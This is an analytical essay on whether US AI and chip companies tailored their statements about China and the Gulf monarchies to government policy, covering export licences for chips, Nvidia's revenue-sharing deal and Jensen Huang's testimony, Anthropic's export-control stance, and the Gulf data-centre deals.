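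At first the new Trump administration seemed likely to keep trying to contain China. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) says that by May the emphasis was moving towards building a bloc of countries that used American technology. It cites a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", a wider US ban on Huawei's AI chips, and Trump's chip deals in the Middle East. In July the AI Action Plan offered American hardware and software to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance".

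Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied this reasoning to China itself, telling CNBC that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined winning the race as having the world run on American chips, software and models rather than China's. Trump's officials were now justifying chip sales by citing the same race that Biden's officials had cited when they withheld chips.

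*Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that senators from both parties told witnesses at the May hearing that they wanted to beat China, and that Altman, one of the witnesses, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two years earlier, he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. His position on regulation shifted with the government's more clearly than his position on China did, but OpenAI had also become a much larger business with more to lose from regulation.

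### The AI Action Plan submissions

On February 6, 2025, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the consultation, lists 10,068 responses by the March 15 deadline, including submissions from OpenAI (2025), Anthropic (2025) and Google (2025).

The table shows how often "China", "Chinese", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) appear in the main text, excluding footnotes and links. Each word is counted separately, so "CCP-controlled China" counts as two. The Anthropic column covers the company's proposals on national security and energy. Sorting the references by purpose takes some judgement, which does not affect the totals.

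| What the reference supports | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general case for staying ahead of China | 7 | | |
| Warnings about DeepSeek's models | 4 | | |
| Export policy | 12 | 3 | |
| Freer use of copyrighted training data | 6 | | |
| Relief from state laws and a voluntary federal partnership | 3 | | |
| Data centres, power and investment | 3 | | |
| Government use of AI | 1 | | |
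| Government testing of AI models | | 2 | |
| Keeping a procedure for challenging patents | | | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 5 | 2 |

OpenAI's document is 15 pages long and Google's is 12, a difference far too small to account for these totals. Counting mentions of DeepSeek would widen the gap, since OpenAI named it eight times, Anthropic twice and Google never.

More than half of OpenAI's references to China (19 of 36) are in the opening letter from Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Lehane connected China to all five of OpenAI's policy areas in the letter, which supports Transformer's finding, but OpenAI mentioned China less consistently in its detailed proposals. For example, it did not mention China when it explained how agencies should buy and approve AI tools, even though it stood to gain directly from the changes it proposed.

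Copyright is the clearest case of OpenAI citing China to support a policy it would have wanted anyway. The company argued that Chinese developers would train on copyrighted work regardless of the law. If American companies could not do the same under the "fair use" exception, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI trains its own models on such work, so it had an obvious reason to want the exception.

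Anthropic mentioned China far less than OpenAI did, but it asked for much tighter controls. It wanted BIS to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, which was still legal to sell to China. Many countries could then buy up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips per order, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic wanted that limit lowered. It also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling be required to sign agreements with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

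OpenAI wanted to keep China under strict controls while making it easier to sell almost everywhere else. It proposed keeping the three tiers of countries in Biden's AI diffusion rule, but moving more countries into the top tier and scrapping national limits on computing power. Google asked for "balanced" controls and complained that the diffusion rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. It mentioned China only when arguing to keep a review procedure that lets companies challenge bad patents, where it noted that more patents were going to Chinese holders.

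Meta cited competition with China to oppose export controls on open models, which would restrict its own products. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes its argument that the United States needs open models "to win the AI race", and that the controls would let Chinese companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Microsoft asked for investment in infrastructure, AI skills training and access to data, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

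The companies' policy requests differed roughly as their businesses would suggest, but their vocabulary was more alike. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump's January order on AI "dominance", and both OpenAI and Google quoted Vice President JD Vance. Google looked forward to a "golden era of opportunity". Anthropic credited chip restrictions to Trump's first term and said only that they had since been "enhanced", without naming Biden, who had introduced the most important ones.

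This is some evidence, though not strong, that companies adopt the government's language to keep on good terms with it. The consultation asked how to sustain American "dominance", so the companies were partly repeating the question. OpenAI's proposals also came mostly from a plan it had published in January, a week before Trump took office, although it already knew which administration would read them. And Anthropic defended parts of Biden's policy, asking Trump's officials to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a testing body set up under Biden, and to build on Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security.

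Phenomenal World observes that no major technology company dared to suggest in March 2025 that China should get leading American AI hardware. By September, after Trump had allowed some chip sales, such arguments were easier to make. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told an Axios event that controls on the most advanced chips should stay, but that there was "an opportunity" to spread American technology around the world. Chipmakers had always had a commercial reason to say this, but the change in government policy seems to have made it safe to say in public, though Jensen Huang of Nvidia had himself lobbied for that change.

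Amodei did not follow, and said at the same event that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said there that he measured success by market share. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* had already praised the plan's approach to infrastructure and federal adoption but called strict export controls a crucial next step. Anthropic had thus kept its position on chips through a change of president and a reversal of policy. That counts against the idea that it was simply repeating what officials wanted to hear, although tight controls still suited its business.

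### Softer and harder turns in 2026

The US government's position on China was not consistent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the government's decision to let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions as a sign that it was not consistently racing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent changed his emphasis within one spring. He first wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. In mid-May, while Trump was at a summit in China, Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead.

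OpenAI's tone softened in the same week. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Lehane told journalists in Washington that countries "including China" could take part in a global system for governing AI. Lehane had also signed the March 2025 letter that described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030", so a change of staff cannot explain the change in tone.

The two positions are compatible, because a country can join safety talks while its companies remain unable to buy American chips. Altman had also called for dialogue with China in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI may also have been responding to the technology itself, since Congress was worried that month about models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, that could find software flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Even so, OpenAI stressed cooperation in the week when doing so was most useful to the White House, one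 of the closest matches in timing between any company's language and the government's.

Anthropic faced the same technological facts but published the opposite message during the summit, calling for stricter export controls and better protection against the theft of American technology by the Chinese Communist Party. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk less than three months earlier, so it had good reason to avoid irritating the administration further. The message did, however, serve its interest in limiting Chinese competition.

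By the autumn, the government's direction on China was unclear. Xi visited Washington in September, and by October analysts on the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026) were discussing what a new AI dialogue might achieve. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, expected Trump and Xi to continue the talks in Shenzhen in mid-November. But that same month the Commerce Department issued a rule on foreign access to American AI technology over the internet, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). A company could have welcomed either talks or controls and sided with a different part of the administration in each case.

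Nvidia had a more immediate reason to watch the White House. Its board had ruled out Huang's return as chief executive, then reinstated him after 11 days, saying it had received input from "senior levels of the United States government". Trump later said he had felt very strongly that Huang should come back.

### Did Washington follow the companies?

Much of Transformer's history comes from *When the Chips are Down*, a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The study traces how technology companies used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. On this account, the influence ran mainly from companies to the government.

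*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as concluding that people and organisations associated with the US constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and turn it into lasting dominance. This is a narrower claim than saying that China does not compete in AI.

Transformer also reports that each president had a different circle of advisers. Officials who worked on Biden's chip controls had come from the 2021 commission and research institutes that took AGI seriously, and Anthropic shared much of their outlook. Trump's appointees had ties to Scale AI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Peter Thiel, and several of them doubted that AGI was close. If each president listened to different companies, official policy and company language would match in both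 periods without any company changing its position. This explanation fits Anthropic well, since its position hardly changed while the government's did, but it fits OpenAI less well because OpenAI's emphasis changed under both presidents.

This history shows which companies used the race narrative and when, but it cannot show what they would have said if they had needed nothing from the government. It also tends to collect cases where companies did talk about China. Google asked for much the same things in a 12-page submission that mentioned China only twice.

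US officials were also suspicious of China before the industry's campaign began. During the negotiations over the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, Barack Obama said that the United States couldn't let countries like China "write the rules of the global economy". Companies later made very similar arguments about AI, which suggests that they adapted an existing political theme.

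Transformer discloses a possible conflict of interest. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the journalism centre where the article's author works. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic, which its founder and former chief executive joined in 2025. However, the article names the foundation among the groups that shaped Biden's thinking and presents Amodei as a key promoter of the ideas it criticises. If the funding did affect the article, it is not obvious which company benefited.

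## How did export licences bear on what chip sellers said about China?

Chip exports are a better place to look for government influence than AI policy in general, because each licensing decision has a date and some have a price. Between 2022 and 2026 the US government closed the Chinese market to Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, reopened it, and then tightened the rules again. If licences shaped what chip sellers said about China, their statements should have changed in line with those decisions.

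### Chips designed to fit the rules

Under the October 2022 controls, an AI processor needed a licence for China only if it reached both of two limits, one on computing power and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It later slowed the links of its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800.

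In October 2023 BIS stopped considering data links and restricted chips by computing power alone, both in total and relative to the size of the chip. The new limits covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's computing power but a lot of fast memory, so it is poor at training models but good at running them. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) describes Nvidia as building weaker chips to comply with the rules while pressing for more access to China.

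In 2022 Nvidia mostly talked about products, telling investors that it would offer Chinese customers alternatives. In May 2023 Jensen Huang criticised the controls, telling the Financial Times that they had tied Nvidia's hands and that Chinese companies would build their own chips if they couldn't buy American ones. That December Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limits, she would control it "the very next day". A few days later Huang, despite his earlier criticism, said that Nvidia would work with the government on products that complied.

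### Biden's rule and Trump's ban

Nvidia's tone changed in January 2025, when Biden's AI diffusion rule threatened to limit its sales in most of the world. Its statement against the rule, issued a week before Trump took office, also credited his first administration with laying the foundation for America's strength in AI. Nvidia would have opposed the rule under any president because it stood to lose sales, but the praise for Trump didn't support its argument and seems aimed at the incoming government.

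Trump's officials then hurt Nvidia's business in China more than Biden's rule had. They stopped H20 sales in April 2025, after Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter. Nvidia then wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

Huang criticised export controls publicly but was careful about whom he blamed. He told reporters in Taipei in May that the controls had been "a failure", and told investors on a call that a $50 billion market was now closed to American companies. But he measured the failure from the start of Biden's term, when, he said, Nvidia had nearly 95% of the Chinese market, and he praised Trump for dropping the diffusion rule. On the investor call he also said that he trusted Trump's plan. Trump's own ban had just cost the company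 billions, so Huang was probably putting most of the blame on Biden to avoid offending the man who could lift it.

In July, as the administration prepared to allow H20 sales again, Huang told CNN that China's military would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time. A few days later, at a trade fair in Beijing, he called Chinese AI models world-class. The two statements do not conflict, but each reassured its audience. The remark about the military also weakens Nvidia's main argument, which is that selling chips to Chinese companies can keep them dependent on American technology. If the risk of being cut off deters the military from using American chips, it should deter those companies too.

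The licences came in August, and AMD had to accept the same 15% cut as Nvidia. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, objected that "chip export controls aren't bargaining chips", Cameron reports. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter to October 2025.

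### The price of the H200

Huang made his most awkward statement about China early that November, when he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race" and complained about cynicism and regulation in the West. A few days earlier, Trump had said he would not let China have Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell line. Within hours of Huang's remarks, Nvidia put out a softer statement in his name, which placed China just behind America and called it vital that America win. Nothing about China had changed in those hours, but Nvidia had replaced a warning that the US was losing under its current policies with a statement the White House could agree with.

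On December 8, 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take a 25% cut in return. The H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia applauded the decision and called it a "thoughtful balance".

The fee was awkward to collect because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bans charging for licence applications. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the government's solution was to route the chips through the United States on their way to China and charge a 25% tariff on them.

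A year later Huang explained under oath how the two sides had reached that figure. Members of two House committees questioned him on December 1, 2026, and released the transcript on December 4. As Cameron quotes it, Huang said that Trump "started at 50 percent", that he suggested 15%, and that he accepted when the president decided on 25%. Nvidia had already agreed to pay 15% on the H20.

BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) quotes another part of the transcript, in which Huang said that a 50% share would have made it very difficult to earn a profit. At roughly Nvidia's usual margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. The company would keep $60 after a 15% share, $50 after 25% and $25 after 50%, before paying for research and overheads. So the claim is plausible only if Nvidia expected thinner margins in China than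 elsewhere. In any case, the president and the chief executive were personally bargaining over the price of a national-security permission, and the government now had a financial reason to want the sales to look safe.

Huang told the committees that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift", and put the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year. He called the government's demand for 25% unusual, according to BigGo Finance, but would not judge whether it was proper. He said Nvidia would comply if the government followed proper procedures and treated the whole industry alike. He would "of course comply" with the same demand for Blackwell chips, which remain barred.

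The licences have been worth little to the chip sellers so far. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish Nvidia's and AMD's licence records for China, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved about 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s. But the entries read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

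In July 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China, BigGo Finance reports. Beijing had first blocked imports and then allowed small quantities. Nvidia confirmed its first H200 sales in China in August, but it wrote off $400 million of surplus stock. Stan (2026) notes in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* that the company still forecast no data-centre revenue from the country.

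### November 2026

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, leaving Colette Kress in charge. Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to step down* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell more than 10% before the market opened. The board had been investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, who had been in a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. That Singapore company had bought Nvidia chips and faced questions over whether it had diverted them to China. Huang has since said that he did not believe the former executive was a spy and never gave her confidential information.

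Three days later the government issued new chip rules aimed at remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad instead of importing the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes, which took effect on November 19. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, although buyers headquartered in the US can qualify for an exemption.

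BIS's press release (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely say that someone else wrote their rules, so the wording suggests a disagreement inside the government. It also leaves a chip company less sure which officials it needs to please.

On November 17, during Nvidia's quarterly call with investors, Kress said the company had stopped shipping the approved chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of them at $2.4 billion. Even if all those sales fell in the latest quarter, they made up only about 2% of that quarter's revenue. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The same day, Nvidia announced a board committee, made up entirely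 of independent directors, to oversee export controls and national-security risks.

*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump publicly called for Huang's return the day before the board reinstated him on November 23, and afterwards called him a "Great Patriot and National Treasure". Nvidia said the government's input had made the board confident that his return posed no security risk. Huang later told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang therefore owed both his export licences and, at least in part, his job to the administration.

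### Did the message change when the revenue disappeared?

Nvidia lost its Chinese data-centre revenue more than once, and Huang was in charge for most of that time. This makes it possible to roughly separate the effect of losing revenue from the effect of changing leaders.

| Date | Chief executive | AI chip sales to China | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Huang | Just cut off by Washington | Export controls have failed |
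| November 2025 | Huang | Close to zero, as Beijing discouraged purchases | China will win the race; then, America must win it |
| April 2026 | Huang | None yet of the newly approved chips | Giving up the market is a "disservice to our country" |
| November 17, 2026 | Kress | Halted | Shipments have stopped; no reason given |
| December 2026 | Huang | Still halted | Licensed sales help America; smuggling is real |

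Huang argued for selling to China in every period when he was in charge, whether or not Nvidia was earning anything there. Money could still have been a motive, because the prospect of revenue from China remained throughout. A market worth $100 billion a year gives a company a reason to argue for access even if it currently earns nothing there, and perhaps a stronger reason than if it were already selling freely.

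Nvidia stopped making the argument publicly under Kress and resumed under Huang, which suggests that the choice of leader mattered. But Kress's caution in 2026 probably reflects the company's legal trouble more than a different opinion about China. She ran Nvidia for 11 days, during an investigation and just after a new rule, and finance chiefs choose their words carefully on investor calls. A year earlier, when Nvidia's sales in China were also close to zero, she had told investors that she was disappointed and that Nvidia would keep pressing for the right to compete.

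Huang did not return completely to his old message. In 2025 he had claimed there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Under oath in December 2026, he no longer denied that smuggling happened and called it a "complex problem", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. New evidence about smuggling and the danger of lying under oath are much better explanations for this change than revenue, which cannot explain it because he needed licences as much as ever.

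Huang still played down the threat in the interview. He said he was not aware that China's military used Nvidia chips, or that Chinese intelligence was interested in the company's technology. Mast's committee says the approved buyers included companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. According to the summary in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang would sell to a company involved in genocide if the law allowed it. Both committees have Republican chairmen who oppose the sales, and they chose the excerpts. Still, the answers are consistent with Huang's general position that the government should judge customers and Nvidia should follow the rules.

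Huang shows the same deference in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He opens the policy section by claiming that "America must win the global AI competition" and adds that "the U.S. government sets policy". He doesn't ask for licences or mention the $100 billion market. He writes that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, which is an odd admission because he had spent three years arguing publicly about export controls.

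Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, faced hostility from both parties when he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, its Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify his sales. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that outside the hearing that week, Huang still defended licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence.

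There is also direct evidence that the White House tried to influence what Huang said. Before the House interview, White House lawyers emailed his team to say that Trump did not plan to use executive privilege, which could have kept his conversations with Huang secret. Cameron, citing Politico, reports that the email asked Huang to comment only with "thoughtful consideration" of the possible effect on foreign policy or national security. Huang's lawyer said that nobody had told him to withhold anything. White House lawyers often take an interest in testimony about talks with a president, so the email is not sinister in itself. But few executives would ignore such a request, and this one came while Trump was openly considering a government stake in Nvidia.

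### AMD and the companies that buy chips

AMD gives some idea of what a chipmaker in Nvidia's position says under a different leader. It too designed a weaker chip for China, the MI308, lost those sales in April 2025 and expected a charge of up to $800 million. Lisa Su, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that AMD was ready to pay the 15% share. Her call in September for wider exports, though not of the most advanced chips, made far fewer headlines than Huang's statements. The companies' similar needs can explain why they asked for similar things. Huang's statements probably got more attention partly because of his personality and partly because Nvidia had much more to lose.

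The companies that buy Nvidia's chips had the opposite interest, which became public with the GAIN AI Act. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, proposed the bill in 2025 with Warren's support. A chipmaker that wanted a licence to sell advanced chips to China or another country under an arms embargo would first have had to certify that American customers were not waiting for the chips. The Senate included a version in its annual defence bill that October.

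The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it did too. Both companies were buying as many AI chips as they could get, and the bill would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. It would also have made it easier for trusted American companies to send chips to their own data centres abroad. Anthropic also backed the bill. Google and Meta had not taken a position, according to the Journal.

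Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. It said the bill would limit competition around the world to solve a problem that did not exist. Huang went to Congress in early December and called the bill even more harmful than the diffusion rule. White House officials also opposed it, and Congress left it out of the final defence bill. Trump approved the H200 sales within a week of Huang's visit.

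Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill because it would help them get chips, even though the White House opposed it. They need the government at least as much as Nvidia does, since both sell cloud services to the Pentagon, so deference would have led them to oppose the bill or stay out of the argument. Commercial interest therefore predicts their position better. Amazon gave its support in private, perhaps because it feared the White House or feared upsetting its main chip supplier.

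In his Senate statement a year later, Huang said that America should "always have access to the most advanced chips first" and get more of them than any other country. That is very close to the purpose of the bill he had fought. His two positions are consistent if he thinks American customers already get chips first. But endorsing the principle puts no burden on Nvidia, whereas the bill would have let the government delay a licence while the company proved that American customers came first.

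### Anthropic's quarrel with Nvidia

Anthropic has been the most vocal of the chip buyers. In April 2025 it published a post urging the government to keep the diffusion rule and make parts of it stricter. As evidence that smuggling was a real problem, it cited people who had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy bump or packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" and said American companies should focus on innovation.

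Both companies were partly right. Customs officers had made those seizures, but the goods were ordinary processors and graphics cards, and Nvidia's data-centre systems are far too heavy to hide under a coat. Huang's testimony in December 2026 supports Anthropic's larger claim that smugglers were getting Nvidia's AI chips into China.

The quarrel became personal in June 2025, when Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Dario Amodei said and suggested Amodei believed AI was so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called that an outrageous lie. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia chips. When the companies announced the deal, Huang said he had long admired Amodei's work.

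The investment does not seem to have softened Anthropic's position. In January 2026, two months after the deal and six weeks after Trump approved H200 sales to China, Amodei said in Davos that selling such chips to China was like "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He was criticising both the president's decision and the business of a major investor and supplier. According to EconoTimes, he was still arguing in December 2026 that America should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

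These statements come close to being against Anthropic's interest, since Nvidia and the White House could both have made business harder for it. But the company also gains if Chinese developers have less computing power, and it needed Nvidia's chips whatever it said about China. At most, the record shows that a large investment and a change in government policy weren't enough to change Anthropic's position.

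Nvidia's position on exports did not change either. Its executives spoke more politely about Anthropic, as executives usually do about a company when they invest in it. The two companies did business while still disagreeing about China.

### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Nvidia's case for exports depends on software as much as on chips. Developers write AI programs for Nvidia chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform, and moving that work to another chip takes time and money. Huang argues that if Chinese developers can buy American chips, they will keep building on American technology, and the revenue will pay for the next generation of it. If they can't, he says, Huawei gets a protected home market where it can improve its products before selling them to the rest of the world.

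This is a serious argument, even though Nvidia has an interest in it. Many companies have grown strong behind trade barriers, and almost all Chinese developers used Nvidia's platform before the controls. Huang had also been saying since 2023 that bans would push China to build its own chips, well before he had any deal with Trump to defend.

The strongest reply is that Beijing decides how dependent China becomes. It can let its companies import enough chips to train their best models, where computing power is scarcest, and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. Beijing's treatment of the H200 looks much like this, since it blocked the chips at first and then allowed small quantities. Washington was prepared to sell a substantial amount, as the H200s it licensed equal about 3.9 million H20s in raw computing power.

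Huang could answer, probably correctly, that Washington taught Beijing to be cautious. A Chinese company that designed its systems around the H800 lost its supply in 2023, and one that switched to the H20 lost it again in April 2025. But that history weakens the case for selling now, because one more licence will not persuade Chinese buyers that supply will last. Nvidia's argument was strongest in 2022, when it had nearly the whole Chinese market and Beijing was not yet turning its chips away. Most of that support has gone, but Huang still makes much the same argument, and Nvidia still has a $100 billion market to win.

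## Do companies judge the Gulf monarchies as they judge China?

China is a one-party state and a rival of the United States, so a company that criticises it could be acting on principle or following US policy. The Gulf monarchies help separate these explanations because they are also undemocratic, but Washington treats them as partners.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has no political parties, free press or open elections, according to The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026). Freedom House, a US group that rates political freedom, gives it 18 points out of 100. In the group's 2025 ratings, China and Saudi Arabia got 9 points each. If a company objects to authoritarian government as such, it should be about as critical of Saudi Arabia as of China, and only a little less critical of the UAE. If it instead follows official policy, it should criticise China and speak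 well of both monarchies.

### The deals and the permissions behind them

Since October 2023, American companies have needed licences to send advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, partly because officials feared that the chips would end up in China.

Microsoft moved early, investing $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). Microsoft later gave its total spending in the country between 2023 and 2029 as $15.2 billion. Under licences from the Biden administration, it built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there. In September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of another 60,400, which would nearly quadruple its capacity.

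OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, a week after Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The one-gigawatt data centre would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. G42 is building it as part of a five-gigawatt campus, where the computing power is reserved for large US cloud companies and other approved providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE also agreed to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

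In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due in 2026. But war has made the site harder to build. In March 2026 Iran attacked Gulf states that host American forces and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later its armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners now want to spread the campus over smaller, better protected sites, though Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. OpenAI has nevertheless signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), which adds that funds in the region were reportedly discussing a financing round of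 $20 billion to $30 billion.

xAI chose Saudi Arabia. Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain in November 2025, at a Washington investment forum where Trump and the Saudi crown prince also spoke, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports. All the data centres in the kingdom had a combined capacity of only 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. Humain also invested $3 billion in xAI and now holds SpaceX shares instead, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Humain says that the war has not delayed its building programme. In October it announced another 84 megawatts of capacity with Nvidia, including 50 for an American customer it did not name, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW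 AI computing plan* (2026) reports.

In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries. The UAE government and certain companies no longer need licences for AI chips there. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists G42, Amazon and xAI among these companies. Saudi Arabia does not have this status. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) gives mainly military reasons for the change, including the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also says the UAE reaffirmed its promise to invest in American data centres.

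Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), G42 must become a US company by April 6, 2027 or apply again for its exemption. Hancock reports that G42 executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

### What the companies say

| Company | On China | On its Gulf partners |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | American AI must prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (March 2025) | Stargate UAE belongs to a programme "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships" (May 2025) |
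| Microsoft | The race will go to whichever country's technology the rest of the world adopts (May 2025) | The flow of chips and models "requires trust between nations" (November 2025) |
| Anthropic | The US and its allies must stay ahead of "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party" (May 2026) | Declined to comment on Abu Dhabi's stake in the company (June 2026) |
| xAI | Musk called himself "kind of pro-China" (July 2023) | Musk and Humain presented their project as a business partnership (2025–26) |

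OpenAI's two statements, made only ten weeks apart, are the hardest to reconcile. *Introducing Stargate UAE* mentions OpenAI's coordination with the US government three times, thanks Trump and looks forward to a "democratically powered AI network". It does not mention China or explain how an absolute monarchy would help to build such a network.

OpenAI had given a partial answer earlier that month, when it defined "democratic AI" by how people use the technology. Its examples included free competition and stopping governments from using AI to amass control. A monarchy could host democratic AI under that definition, but OpenAI's choice of G42 as a partner makes this hard to believe. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the Emirati government was spying on users of ToTok, a messaging app that a Citizen Lab researcher later linked to G42. The Intercept quotes an engineer who worked at G42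 at the time as saying that AI analysed all the app's conversations for anything the government considered suspicious. OpenAI needed to explain what would stop the Emirati government from using OpenAI's models in the same way.

Microsoft has less to explain because it did not describe the UAE project as democratic. It justified the deal by citing security rules, local jobs and good relations between the two countries. Microsoft had also worked closely with both governments on its G42 investment under Biden, so its position did not begin with Trump. Its 2025 account credits "the Trump administration" by name but calls Biden's only "the previous administration", which is a small sign of deference.

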